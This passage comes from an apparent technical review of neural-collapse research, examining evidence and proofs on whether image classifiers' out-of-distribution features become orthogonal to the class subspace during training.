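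A starting value of 0.2 is high for a thousand classes in 768 dimensions, even though it is lower than the 0.32 above. If the class means pointed evenly in all directions, the average squared cosine would be $1/768$, so OrthoDev could be at most 0.036. An average absolute cosine of 0.2 implies an average squared cosine of at least 0.04, which is about 30 times larger. The OOD mean for that dataset therefore lay along a direction that many class means shared. The ID global mean is an obvious candidate. If so, the slight fall during fine-tuning may only mean that the global mean got shorter relative to the class means.

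Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the low start to pretraining, which they think brings on the terminal phase early. They give no training error for the run, so we can't tell whether the network was in that phase. A simpler explanation is that a network that has learned to distinguish thousands of kinds of object already gives different directions to many of the objects that count as unseen during fine-tuning. If so, the low OrthoDev comes from earlier training on similar images and is weak evidence about what happens to classes the network has never seen.

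Lanzillotta and colleagues found that pretraining speeds up neural collapse, which supports part of the first explanation. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, pretrained and randomly initialised networks both approached the same collapsed geometry, but the pretrained ones got close to it within the first 1,500 steps, much sooner than the others. The comparison covers only the training classes, so it does not show whether OOD features follow the same pattern.

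To remove the effect of pretraining, Ben Ammar and colleagues also trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 150 epochs. It reached 72.07% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for a fine-tuned ViT-B. Its NC1, NC2 and OrthoDev fell more steeply than those of the pretrained networks, but its OrthoDev ended slightly higher.

The steeper fall is the paper's best evidence that training itself lowers OrthoDev in a vision transformer, because this network was not pretrained. But one would also expect a steeper fall if the OOD mean stayed at the global mean while the training classes moved apart, since a pretrained network's class means start further apart and its OrthoDev has less far to fall. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the centred projection of the OOD mean at the same checkpoints, which Ben Ammar and colleagues do not report.

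The slightly higher end value is also hard to interpret because the two ViT-Bs differ in accuracy by 27 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of being a better classifier.

In the same run, the ViT-B trained from scratch separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 95.96% and an FPR95 of 13.86%. The ResNet-18 scored 86.61% and 57.81% with the same kind of detector. This is surprising because the ViT-B mislabels more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, while the ResNet-18 classifies them far more accurately. Ben Ammar and colleagues call the performance reasonable and do not explain the difference. The result is weak evidence for any conclusion until someone repeats the run.

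### The spread and angles of unseen classes

OrthoDev reduces an entire OOD dataset to its mean. Ben Ammar and colleagues therefore made two further measurements to test whether the OOD data form a single cluster and whether that cluster is positioned like an additional class alongside the training classes.

The first applies the NC1 measure to the classes of the OOD dataset. It is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

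where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around their global mean and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero. The result is small when each class is compact relative to the distances between classes. For the training classes it tended to zero, as neural collapse predicts. For OOD classes it either grew or levelled off at a higher value. CIFAR-10 gave lower values than the other OOD data when the network had trained on CIFAR-100, which Ben Ammar and colleagues put down to the overlap between the labels of the two datasets.

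They take the high values as a sign that the OOD classes merge into one cluster around $\mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}$. High values show that the means of the OOD classes are close together compared with the spread inside each class, but not that the spread is small or where the features are. Suppose two training classes have collapsed to the points $+1$ and $-1$ on a line, and every image from two unseen classes lands on one of these points. The first unseen class puts 55% of its images on $+1$ and the second puts 45% there. Their means are $0.1$ and $-0.1$, so the variance between classes is 0.01 and the variance within each is 0.99. NC1 is then $\tfrac12 \times 99$, or about 50, even though the OOD images form no separate cluster. A network that scatters unseen images over its known classes would therefore also produce a high NC1.

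The second measurement is the equal-angle part of NC2, with the whole OOD dataset counted as one additional class. It takes the absolute difference between the cosine of each pair of centred means and the value expected for a simplex ETF, then averages over all pairs. It settled below 0.10 in every experiment. Adding the OOD data made little difference to the trend, except that the values were higher when CIFAR-10 was the training set. Ben Ammar and colleagues infer that the OOD cluster keeps the same angle to every training class.

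The average is a poor guide to this, because few of the pairs involve OOD data. With CIFAR-10 there are eleven means and 55 pairs, and ten of those pairs (18%) include the OOD mean. If every other pair met its target exactly, the cosines with the OOD mean could miss theirs by 0.55 on average and the overall average would still be 0.10. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, only 100 of 5,050 pairs (2%) include the OOD mean. A cosine can miss its target by about 1 at most, so these pairs can add only about 0.02 to the average, wherever the OOD mean lies. The near-identical trends are therefore uninformative for CIFAR-100. OOD pairs affect the average more with CIFAR-10, where including the OOD data did raise the value. Averaging the OOD pairs separately would answer the question directly.

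Ben Ammar and colleagues tested the other half of NC2, that class means have equal lengths, only on the training classes. They argue that the length of the OOD mean doesn't matter for detection because the mean's projection onto the principal components should vanish, which assumes NC5.

### Classes that enter and leave the training set

Lanzillotta and colleagues independently tested a related claim in continual learning, where a network learns a sequence of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. They divided the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a ResNet-18 on each task in turn, with 200 epochs for the first. In the experiments relevant here, they used no replay, so the network never saw images from earlier tasks again. During each task, ten classes are in-distribution and ninety are not. The ninety are either from future tasks, which are new to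 the network, or from past tasks, which it was once trained on.

Every 100 steps, the centred mean of each class was projected onto the class subspace of the current task, and the projection lengths were averaged over the classes of each task. The average length was near zero for future classes. It dropped sharply for past classes soon after the switch to a new task, and from then on past and future classes behaved alike.

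In this design, each class takes a turn as unseen, current and past, and the assignment of classes to tasks changes from run to run. Differences between the groups therefore can't come from differences in content, such as digits against animals, as they can when comparing CIFAR-10 with SVHN. All the classes come from one dataset, so the unseen ones are near OOD, which is the harder case. Lanzillotta and colleagues also take the length for each class before averaging, so the means of different unseen classes can't cancel one another, as they can in $\mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}$.

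They repeated the measurement under three rules for handling the output layer. In class-incremental learning, one output layer grows as new classes arrive. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own output layer. In domain-incremental learning, every task reuses the same labels for new kinds of images. They also tried two more datasets, Tiny ImageNet and CUB-200, using a network pretrained on ImageNet for CUB-200. They say all of these show the same pattern. They also used a pretrained vision transformer in their experiments on forgetting, but they show no projections for it.

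| Dataset | Network | Starting weights | Classes per task | Projection expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | random | 10 | 13% of the mean's length |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | random | 20 | 19% |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | pretrained on ImageNet | 20 | 10% |

The last column gives the chance level for a class subspace of 9 or 19 dimensions. A projection this short could look close to zero on a graph that also shows the longer projections of the current classes. Part of the difference from the current classes also follows from the definition of the class subspace, which contains their centred training means.

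The sharp drop for past classes could come from movement of the features or from a change in the class subspace, which is redefined at each switch as the span of the new task's centred means. A past class mean that did not move would still lose most of its projection if the new subspace pointed elsewhere. Continuing to project the past classes onto their old subspace would show whether they leave it. The features may also get shorter instead of turning. Weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.001% per step at the settings used for CIFAR-100, which is too slow to cause a sudden drop by itself. In class-incremental learning, however, the loss also penalises high scores for past classes, and this could shorten their features more quickly.

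After the second task on CIFAR-100, Lanzillotta and colleagues computed the inner products between all the centred class means. Under all three rules for the output layer, the ten current classes had the regular pattern of neural collapse, while the ten from the first task showed no structure.

Past classes remain distinguishable after this structure is lost. A linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the network's fixed features, recovered past classes much better than the network's own output layer. Pretrained networks lost very little by this measure, even when they replayed few old images. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that what remains of the past classes lies in the orthogonal complement. This fits poorly with the idea that all OOD data merge into one cluster, although past classes are a special case because the network once learned to separate them.

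Future classes matter most for the question of what training does to unseen classes, since the network has never learned them. The mean of each future class projects little onto the class subspace, which supports the interpretation about averages for individual classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe these projections as near zero but do not claim that they decline during a task. They do describe a decline for past classes, which start inside the class subspace because the network was trained to put them there. This shows that a class's projection onto the subspace shrinks after the class leaves the training data, which is a different process from an unfamiliar class gradually becoming orthogonal.

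### Alignment with the classifier's weights

The third study comes closer to measuring individual inputs. Liu and Qin, whose paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, followed a ResNet-18 through its training on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. For every image they took the cosine between the centred feature and the weight vector of the class $\hat c$ that the network predicted,

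$$\frac{\langle h-\mu_G,\ w_{\hat c}\rangle}{\|h-\mu_G\|\,\|w_{\hat c}\|},$$

and averaged it separately over ID and OOD images. The reason for using weight vectors is that NC1 and NC3 together make each centred training feature converge to a multiple of its class's weight vector. ID images had a higher average cosine than OOD images throughout, and the difference was visible early. At epoch 50 a detector based on this alignment and on feature length reached an AUROC of 94.44%, against 91.27% for the network's highest class probability.

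At complete collapse, this average, unlike OrthoDev, can be zero only if every OOD feature is orthogonal to the class subspace after centring. This is because the weight vectors sum to zero at complete collapse, so the inner products of any centred feature with them also sum to zero. The largest of these, which belongs to the predicted class, is therefore never negative, so terms in the average cannot cancel. If a curve of this average fell to zero, it would establish the strictest reading of NC5.

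Liu and Qin make the weaker claim that OOD features align less with the weights than ID features do. This gap could widen just because ID features move towards their weight vectors while OOD features stay where they are.

A low positive cosine between a feature and its predicted class's weight vector is also ambiguous. Let $r$ be the fraction of a centred feature's length that lies in the class subspace. At complete collapse, the cosine is between $r/(C-1)$ and $r$. It equals $r$ if the part in the subspace points towards one class, and $r/(C-1)$ if that part points directly away from one class, at equal angles to the others. With ten classes, a cosine of 0.1 is compatible with any $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9. A low cosine can therefore mean that the feature is nearly orthogonal to the class subspace, or that it lies mostly within the subspace but between the classes. Either helps a detector.

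Liu and Qin also argue that OOD features should stay closer to the origin than ID features, because ID features have to move outwards to form a simplex ETF and OOD features are under no such pressure. They show this for finished networks, without tracking it across training, but it does not hold for every network. They measure distance by the sum of the absolute values of a feature's coordinates, and in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 this measure did not show OOD features to be closer. Adding it to their detector left the average AUROC unchanged at about 90.5% for that network, but raised it from 84.4% to 88.6% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A feature can be close to the origin without being orthogonal to anything, so this effect would not be evidence for NC5 even where it holds.

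Their results also suggest how much two networks of the same kind can differ. The detector that scored 94.44% on SVHN at epoch 50 of one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 scored 90.80% on a finished ResNet-18 from the OpenOOD benchmark. There it did slightly worse than the highest class probability, which scored 91.46%, so it lost the advantage it had on the first network. The comparison shows that a curve from one network is weak evidence for a general claim about how OOD features behave. It doesn't show that separation declines late in training, because the two networks may have had different training recipes.

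### Missing measurements

Ben Ammar and colleagues report no repeated runs for their OrthoDev curves, and Liu and Qin show the curve of a single network. Only Lanzillotta and colleagues list several random seeds. The large differences on CIFAR, such as the gap between the ViT-B and the ResNet-18, may well appear again in repeated runs. The fall on ImageNet and the higher final value of the ViT-B trained from scratch are small enough that they might not.

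None of the three studies compares its curves with a chance level. For the networks that started from random weights, a checkpoint saved before the first training step could have provided one.

These studies also don't plot how the distribution over individual inputs changes during training, which is the largest gap for anyone interested in detection. Abrahao found single OOD features almost entirely inside the ID subspace of a trained ResNet-18, but none of these studies' published curves shows whether such features start there or move there during training. Ben Ammar and colleagues could compute the missing curves from the checkpoints they had already saved, since the NECO ratio needs only the features and a set of principal components.

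All three teams studied image classifiers. A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, and Lanzillotta and colleagues cite work on neural collapse in such models. But a vocabulary usually has far more entries than the model has feature dimensions, the same obstacle as for ViT-B on ImageNet, so the CIFAR results can't be assumed to apply to language models.

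## What theory predicts for features of unseen classes

Two papers offer theorems about the features of unseen classes. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove a result about the NECO ratio of the average OOD feature, and Lanzillotta and colleagues derive formulas for how the features of an OOD class change late in training. Both assume that the average OOD feature is orthogonal to the class structure, so neither explains why it would be orthogonal. Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory also implies nearly the opposite of orthogonality for individual inputs.

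### The theorem about the NECO ratio

*NECO* proves a theorem about networks that satisfy NC1, NC2 and NC5. For some number $d$ of principal components much smaller than the dimension of the feature space, the average OOD feature in such a network has a NECO ratio of zero, while ID inputs have a ratio above zero. But NC5 is itself the assumption that the average OOD feature is perpendicular to every class mean. The theorem expresses this assumption in terms of the detector, and it would be valid even if no real network satisfied NC5.

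The proof by Ben Ammar and colleagues uses a lemma that PCA preserves orthogonality, meaning that perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular when projected onto the leading components. The lemma is false whenever the projection drops a dimension. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but both project to 1 on the first axis, so the product of their projections is 1, not 0. If the columns of $P$ are the $d$ leading components, $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. Ben Ammar and colleagues mistakenly take $PP^\top$ to be the identity too, which is true only if $d$ equals the full dimension.

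Two other steps in the proof are doubtful. The first uses NC1 and NC2 to conclude that the class means form an orthogonal basis, but NC2 only fixes the angles between the centred means. For example, the class means $e_1+e_4$, $e_2+e_4$ and $e_3+e_4$ satisfy NC2, yet any two of them have a cosine of 0.5. The second sets $d=C$, but at complete collapse the ID features vary in only $C-1$ directions, so the last of the $C$ components is arbitrary. It could point along the OOD mean, which would then have a ratio of 1.

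The conclusion can still be rescued by a short argument that *NECO* does not contain. Let $M$ be the span of the class means, $V$ the subspace spanned by the chosen principal components, and $m$ the average OOD feature. If $V$ lies inside $M$, then

$$\langle \mu_c, m\rangle = 0 \ \text{for every } c \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \perp M \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \perp V \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_V\,m = 0 .$$

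At complete collapse, the components with non-zero variance span the class subspace, which is part of $M$, so $d=C-1$ satisfies the condition. If $V$ is all of $M$, every ID feature also has a ratio of 1, because the feature equals its class mean. This version requires NC1 and NC5, but not NC2.

Ben Ammar and colleagues ran the detector with settings that do not meet the condition on $V$. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, their best results used 130 components when the OOD data was CIFAR-100 and 250 when it was SVHN. The ten class means span at most ten dimensions, so at least 120 dimensions of the smaller subspace are perpendicular to all of them. NC5 does not limit how much of the OOD mean lies in those dimensions.

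The theorem also describes a limit, and a network near the limit can have a ratio far from zero. If the class means are perpendicular to one another, the squared ratio of the OOD mean with respect to $M$ is the sum of its squared cosines with the class means. It follows that

$$\frac{\|P_M\,m\|}{\|m\|} \ \ge\ \sqrt{C}\cdot\mathrm{OrthoDev} .$$

An OrthoDev of 0.1 therefore implies a ratio of at least 0.32 with ten classes. With a hundred classes it implies a ratio of 1, so the OOD mean lies entirely in the span of the class means. The more classes there are, the closer OrthoDev has to be to zero for the theorem to be informative about the detector.

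### How the class subspace becomes fixed

Lanzillotta and colleagues try to describe what training does to an OOD class. They start at a step $t_0$ in the terminal phase and assume that NC3 holds exactly from then on, so the last layer's weight vectors span the class subspace $S$.

A change to a feature perpendicular to $S$ therefore leaves the class scores, and so the loss, unchanged. In the other direction, if $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores for one training image, the gradient with respect to its feature is

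$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = W^\top g ,$$

where the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors. This is a weighted sum of weight vectors, so it lies in $S$.

From this, Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on the loss changes features only within $S$. The class means can still move, but the centred means keep the same span. They call this subspace stabilisation. They take the loss to have no effect on the part of a feature outside $S$, so that part would stay fixed if nothing else changed the weights.

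Weight decay is the other influence. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, it multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Lanzillotta and colleagues approximate the feature as a linear function of the network's parameters, so the feature shrinks by the same factor. Inside $S$ the loss can counteract the shrinkage, but outside it nothing does. Writing $h_\perp$ for the part of the feature outside $S$, they get

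$$h_\perp(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{\,t-t_0}\; h_\perp(t_0) .$$

They then apply this to an OOD class $k$. By their definition, its average feature has no part in $S$, so the whole average shrinks:

$$\mu_k(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{\,t-t_0}\,\mu_k(t_0), \qquad \sigma_k^2(t) \in \Theta\!\left(\beta_t + (1-\eta\lambda)^{2(t-t_0)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the class's features around their mean, and $\Theta$ means that this variance stays between two fixed multiples of the expression in brackets. The paper calls $\beta_t$ the norm of the centred class means, but in the proof it is their squared norm. The first term of the variance comes from inside $S$ and the second from outside it.

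Each OOD feature's projection onto $S$ can be written as a combination of the centred class means. To get the variance formula, Lanzillotta and colleagues also assume, without deriving it, that the covariance of the coefficients keeps a constant size over time. This means that OOD images remain as spread out inside the class subspace, relative to the distances between training classes, as they were at $t_0$.

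### How fast the decay is

In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, the learning rate was a constant 0.1 and the decay coefficient 0.0001, so each step multiplies the outside part by 0.99999. Training on a task's 5,000 images for 200 epochs, with 64 images per step, takes about 15,600 steps. After one task, the outside part still has about 86% of its length, even if NC3 holds from the first step. Halving it takes about 69,000 steps, and reducing it to 1% takes about 460,000, or nearly 30 tasks.

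Their pretrained vision transformer had a learning rate and a decay coefficient of 0.0001 each. Over the 40 epochs of the first task, about 800 steps, the factor would remove less than 0.001% of the outside part. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent and this network used AdamW, but AdamW shrinks the weights by the same factor. Weight decay would therefore have almost no effect on where OOD features end up in such a network.

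The decay also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 they used for detection with a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 towards zero along a cosine curve over 200 epochs. Summing the learning rates gives a decay factor of about 0.14 for the whole run, but 0.95 for the last 50 epochs. The decay is therefore weakest late in training, when neural collapse is most advanced and the theory's assumptions are most plausible.

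These figures use the linear approximation, which sets the rate of decay but is wrong for many deep networks. Suppose that multiplying all the parameters $\theta$ by a number $a$ multiplies every feature by $a^L$. Such a feature map is homogeneous of degree $L$. Differentiating $h(a\theta) = a^L h(\theta)$ with respect to $a$ at $a=1$ gives

$$J\theta = L\,h ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the feature with respect to the parameters. Lanzillotta and colleagues use $J\theta \approx h$, which is the case $L=1$. In general, the outside part shrinks by a factor of about $1-L\eta\lambda$ per step, so the decay rate is $L$ times larger.

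A plain ReLU network with 17 layers before the classifier and no additive constants or normalisation has $L=17$, so the outside part would keep about 7% of its length over the 15,600 steps above, instead of 86%. A standard ResNet-18 also has 17 layers before its classifier, but it uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a fixed variance and then multiplies them by a learned scale. The size of the preceding weights therefore doesn't affect the normalised outputs. If weight decay applies to all the parameters, including the learned scales, the features have degree 1 and the rate given by Lanzillotta and colleagues is right for ResNet-18.

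### Equal average scores

Lanzillotta and colleagues also connect orthogonality to the network's uncertainty. In a collapsed network whose last layer has no constants $b_c$, a class average is orthogonal to $S$ exactly when the average class scores are equal. The class scores in such a network are proportional to the inner products of the feature with the centred class means.

If the average feature is perpendicular to $S$, its inner product with every centred mean is zero, so the average scores are all zero and therefore equal. Conversely, the centred means add up to zero, so the inner products of any vector with them also add up to zero. If the average scores are all equal, they must then all be zero, and the average feature is perpendicular to every centred mean. If the last layer does have constants, an average feature perpendicular to $S$ has average scores equal to those constants,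 which may differ between classes.

The paper describes this result as OOD data being maximally uncertain, which is more than the proof shows. Suppose a network with three classes gives each OOD image a score of 8 for one class and −4 for the other two, and each class gets the high score on a third of the images. The average score is then zero for every class, so the average feature is orthogonal to $S$. But the network still assigns each image a probability above 99.99% for its highest-scoring class.

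The average probabilities can also be equal when the average scores are not. With two classes, suppose the first class's score is 10 higher than the second's for 43% of the OOD images and 2 lower for the other 57%. The average probability is then about 50% for each class, but the first class's average score is about 3 higher. A uniform average prediction therefore doesn't establish that the average feature is orthogonal. A detector based on the highest class probability measures the confidence of individual predictions, which neither average limits.

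### Gaps in the proof

The formula for the mean requires an unseen class's average feature to stay orthogonal to $S$ at every step after $t_0$. The theory does not show that training makes the average feature orthogonal or keeps it so. In the paper's measurements, the average features of future classes had near-zero projections onto $S$, which supports the definition as an approximation.

A small departure from the definition can reverse the prediction. Suppose the average OOD feature has a component of length 0.2 inside the class subspace $S$ and a component of length 1 outside it, so its cosine with $S$ is 0.20. If the inside component stays the same while the outside component shrinks to 0.14, the cosine rises to 0.82 and the average feature becomes less orthogonal to $S$. Weight decay outside $S$ therefore moves the features away from NC5 unless the inside component is exactly zero or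 shrinks by at least the same factor.

The argument from gradients to features also has a gap. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that the loss gradient is perpendicular to every parameter change that affects training features only outside $S$. They conclude that a gradient step leaves the part of the features outside $S$ unchanged. But one parameter can affect the parts inside and outside $S$, so a gradient step that changes the inside part can also change the outside part.

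In a one-parameter network, the average OOD feature can grow during training, although according to the theorem it should be frozen. Let the feature of a number $x$ be $h(x) = (\theta x,\ \theta x^2)$, and let the two training classes be $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The class means, $(\theta,\theta)$ and $(-\theta,\theta)$, differ only in the first coordinate, so the class subspace is the first axis. Let the classifier's weight vectors lie along that axis. The training features have then collapsed completely, and the loss depends only on the first coordinate. An unseen class made up equally of $x=2$ and $x=-2$ has the average feature $(0, 4\theta)$, which is orthogonal to the class subspace. The usual classification loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so without weight decay gradient descent increases $\theta$ and this average feature gets longer. The angles don't change, because every feature grows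 in proportion to $\theta$.

There is a case in which the conclusion does hold, even for unseen inputs. Suppose the feature is a linear function $h(x) = V u(x)$ of the previous layer's output $u(x)$, and only the matrix $V$ is trained. One gradient step then changes the feature of any input $x'$ by

$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta \sum_i \langle u(x_i), u(x')\rangle\, W^\top g_i ,$$

where the sum runs over the training images. Each $W^\top g_i$ lies in $S$, so the whole change does. However, if a ReLU follows $V$, as in a ResNet, it blocks the change in some coordinates and lets it through in others, and the result can leave $S$. Training the earlier layers changes $u$ as well, and the formula no longer applies.

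Even in this favourable case, training moves the features of unseen inputs within the class subspace. The inner product $\langle u(x_i), u(x')\rangle$ is large when the previous layer represents the two images similarly, so the features of wolf pictures would tend to move with those of dog pictures. These movements may not cancel when averaged over an unseen class, so a class whose average was orthogonal at $t_0$ could stop being orthogonal, and the definition would no longer apply to it.

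ReLU features create a further difficulty because they can't be negative, so their parts inside and outside the class subspace cannot evolve independently. Suppose three training classes have the means $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The part of each mean outside the class subspace is the global mean, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. If this part shrank to half its length and the inside part stayed the same, the first class mean would become $(0.83,-0.17,-0.17)$, which a ReLU network can't produce.

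For OOD classes, the formulas for the mean and the variance conflict in the long run if no feature coordinate can be negative. Under the mean formula, the average feature tends to zero, so nearly all the features must approach zero. The variance then vanishes too, unless a shrinking minority of images have ever longer features. But under the variance formula, it stays at a level set by $\beta_t$. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a standard ResNet on CIFAR-100. Its feature coordinates cannot be negative, so both formulas can be approximately right only while the decay has not gone far. The decay is 14% per task, which may be why the conflict would not show up in their experiments.

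### What follows for single inputs

The formulas imply a split between the average and the individual feature that neither paper points out. Suppose features can be negative, as in a vision transformer, and take the assumptions of Lanzillotta and colleagues at face value. An OOD input's feature consists of an inside part $s(x)$, whose average over the class is zero but whose spread persists, and an outside part $q(x)$, which decays. If $v = 1-\eta\lambda$ and $k$ is the number of steps since $t_0$, the fraction of the feature's length inside the class subspace is

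$$\frac{\|P_S h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|} = \frac{\|s(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|s(x)\|^2 + v^{2k}\,\|q(x)\|^2}} \ \longrightarrow\ 1 .$$

Each OOD feature with a lasting inside part therefore ends up almost entirely inside the class subspace. The average feature is $v^k$ times the average of $q(x)$, so it gets shorter but stays exactly orthogonal to the subspace. The table shows the shift into the subspace for an input whose feature starts with two equally long parts, with $\eta\lambda = 0.00001$.

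| Steps after $t_0$ | Outside part, compared with its start | Fraction of the single feature inside $S$ | Fraction of the average feature inside $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 15,600 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 69,300 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 230,000 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0 |

A detector based on the NECO ratio would gradually lose its ability to recognise these inputs, because their ratios approach those of ID features. If $\beta_t$ grows, the inside part also gets longer and this happens faster. Lanzillotta and colleagues observed such growth when new classes arrived with their own output weights. They attribute the growth to the small initial size of the new weights, and it stopped when they made that size match the size of the weights from earlier tasks.

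According to the theory, the outside part would not change without weight decay, and a constant $\beta_t$ would keep the fraction near its starting value. The prediction for single inputs therefore depends on the outside part shrinking and on the inside spread persisting, which the theory assumes. If training instead reduced the inside spread faster than the outside part, every OOD feature would become more orthogonal to the training classes, as the strictest reading of NC5 requires.

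In a ResNet, the outside part can't vanish while the inside part survives, but individual OOD features can lie mostly inside $S$ while their average is orthogonal to it. This happens if ten class means are perpendicular and equally long, and equal shares of the OOD images land on each of them. Every OOD feature then has 95% of its length inside $S$. Abrahao's trained ResNet-18 is consistent with this, since individual OOD features also had about 95% of their length in the ID subspace, but that result doesn't show whether the fraction rose during training.

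The theory makes a related prediction about separating two unseen classes from each other. Their means both lie outside $S$, so the distance between them shrinks, while the spread inside $S$ remains. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure separability by the squared distance between the two means divided by the sum of the two variances, and they derive

$$\mathrm{SNR} \in \Theta\!\left(\frac{v^{2k}}{v^{2k} + \beta_t}\right),$$

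where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. With weight decay and a constant $\beta_t$, this tends to zero. The rates above make the loss gradual, since one task removes about 27% of the squared distance. That is compatible with their finding that a new linear classifier could still recover many past classes from the features.

To decide between the predictions for single inputs, one would measure

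$$F(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{S}\,h_t(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_t(x)\|^2}$$

for each unseen class at checkpoints throughout the terminal phase, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the images of the class. This is the share of the total squared length that lies inside the class subspace. If every OOD feature becomes orthogonal, $F$ falls to zero. If the inside spread persists and the rest decays, $F$ rises towards 1, even when the same ratio for the average feature is zero.

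Splitting the numerator and denominator into the contributions of the class mean and the spread around it would show which assumption fails. Repeating the run with different amounts of weight decay, including none, would test whether decay causes the change. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied weight decay in networks that replayed old images and report that stronger decay reduced within-class variation overall. That result does not show whether the variation fell faster inside the class subspace or outside it.

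### Other derivations

Most theory of neural collapse avoids the question of unseen inputs altogether. Many proofs use an unconstrained-features model, which Ben Ammar and colleagues trace to work by Mixon and colleagues in 2020. The model drops the layers that turn images into features and optimises the training features directly, together with the classifier:

$$\min_{W,\,H}\ \ell(WH,\,Y) + \lambda_W\|W\|_F^2 + \lambda_H\|H\|_F^2 .$$

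Each column of $H$ is the feature of one training image, and $Y$ contains the labels. Nothing in the model connects one image's feature to another's, so solving the model doesn't determine the feature of an image that has no column in $H$.

One could add a column for an unseen image and leave it out of the loss. Only the penalty would then affect it, so gradient descent would shrink the feature by a constant factor per step without changing its direction. Its angle to the class subspace would change only if the subspace moved. This toy version gives no reason to expect OOD features to become orthogonal, but it does yield short ones, which fits earlier findings, cited by Lanzillotta and colleagues, that OOD features often collapse towards the origin.

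Results for unequal class sizes come closer to the case of an absent class. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe minority collapse, in which a class's share of the training data falls below a threshold, its features collapse towards the origin, and its weight vector becomes indistinguishable from those of other rare classes. This applies to past classes in class-incremental learning. It doesn't carry over directly to unseen classes, because they have no weight vectors in the output layer, while past classes still do.

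The convergence theorem that Liu and Qin use to motivate their detector also covers only training features, so it doesn't imply that OOD features will align less well with the weight vectors.

Deep linear networks do treat seen and unseen inputs together, because the same matrices multiply every input. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks with $N$ layers and no ReLUs. They assumed squared loss, input data preprocessed so that all directions have equal strength, and initial weight matrices equal to a small number $\varepsilon$ times an orthogonal matrix. With $C$ outputs and $p$ dimensions per layer, they proved that gradient descent learns within a block of only $2C$ dimensions in each layer. In the remaining $p-2C$ dimensions, each layer before the last just multiplies its input by

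$$\rho(t) = \varepsilon\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t .$$

For ten classes and 512 dimensions, that leaves 492 dimensions in which the network learns nothing. The result holds from the first training step, so it doesn't depend on neural collapse. Multiplying the $N-1$ layers before the classifier gives a factor of $\varepsilon^{N-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{(N-1)t}$, so features decay faster in deeper networks, which agrees with the homogeneity argument.

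Yaras and colleagues do not discuss what this result implies for unseen classes. An unseen image generally lies partly in the input directions that the network learns from and partly outside them. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and three layers before the classifier, the network initially multiplies both parts by 0.001. Training increases this factor for some of the learned directions, but outside the learned directions it stays at 0.001 or falls. If the image has a part in the directions whose factor increases, its feature turns towards the learned block, even without weight decay. So does the average feature of an unseen class, unless the class's average image happens to have no part in those directions. In a linear network, training would therefore tend to move both single OOD features and their average into the learned block, whereas under NC5 the average moves out of the class subspace.

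Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, apply similar reasoning to classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. Properties shared by the whole domain, such as the sensor or the style, don't help to tell the classes apart. Representing them therefore does little to reduce the loss, and weight decay and data augmentation make the network less likely to represent them. An image from a different domain would differ mainly in these properties, so its feature may barely reflect the difference. According to this theory, training suppresses directions outside the class subspace for both ID and OOD inputs.

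Yang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets. On a set of colon tissue images with six training classes, variation within classes made up 0.9% of the total variance, and the features effectively varied in about five of their 2,048 dimensions. For five other datasets, the features also varied in roughly as many dimensions as there were classes. The features varied in far more dimensions for the last two datasets, pictures of rocks and of rubbish, where images within each class differed widely.

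They also measured the average length of the part of each feature outside the class subspace, which they define using the leading principal components. This length was greater for OOD than for ID inputs in 38 of 40 ordinarily trained data splits, which counts against the idea that training completely removes the OOD inputs' difference outside the subspace. But ID features have very little length there, so OOD features can exceed them and still lie mostly inside the subspace. For example, if the outside part is 0.01 of an ID feature's length and 0.1 of an OOD feature's, the OOD feature still makes an angle of only about 6 degrees with the subspace.

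## Experiments that change the training

While a network's features collapse, its accuracy also rises, the sizes of its weights change and its learning rate usually falls. If OrthoDev falls over the same epochs, any of these changes could be responsible, so measuring it across checkpoints can't show whether collapse is the cause. An experimenter can instead train two networks so that one collapses more than the other, keeping everything else the same. If collapse causes orthogonality, the more collapsed network's OOD features should be closer to a right angle with the class subspace.

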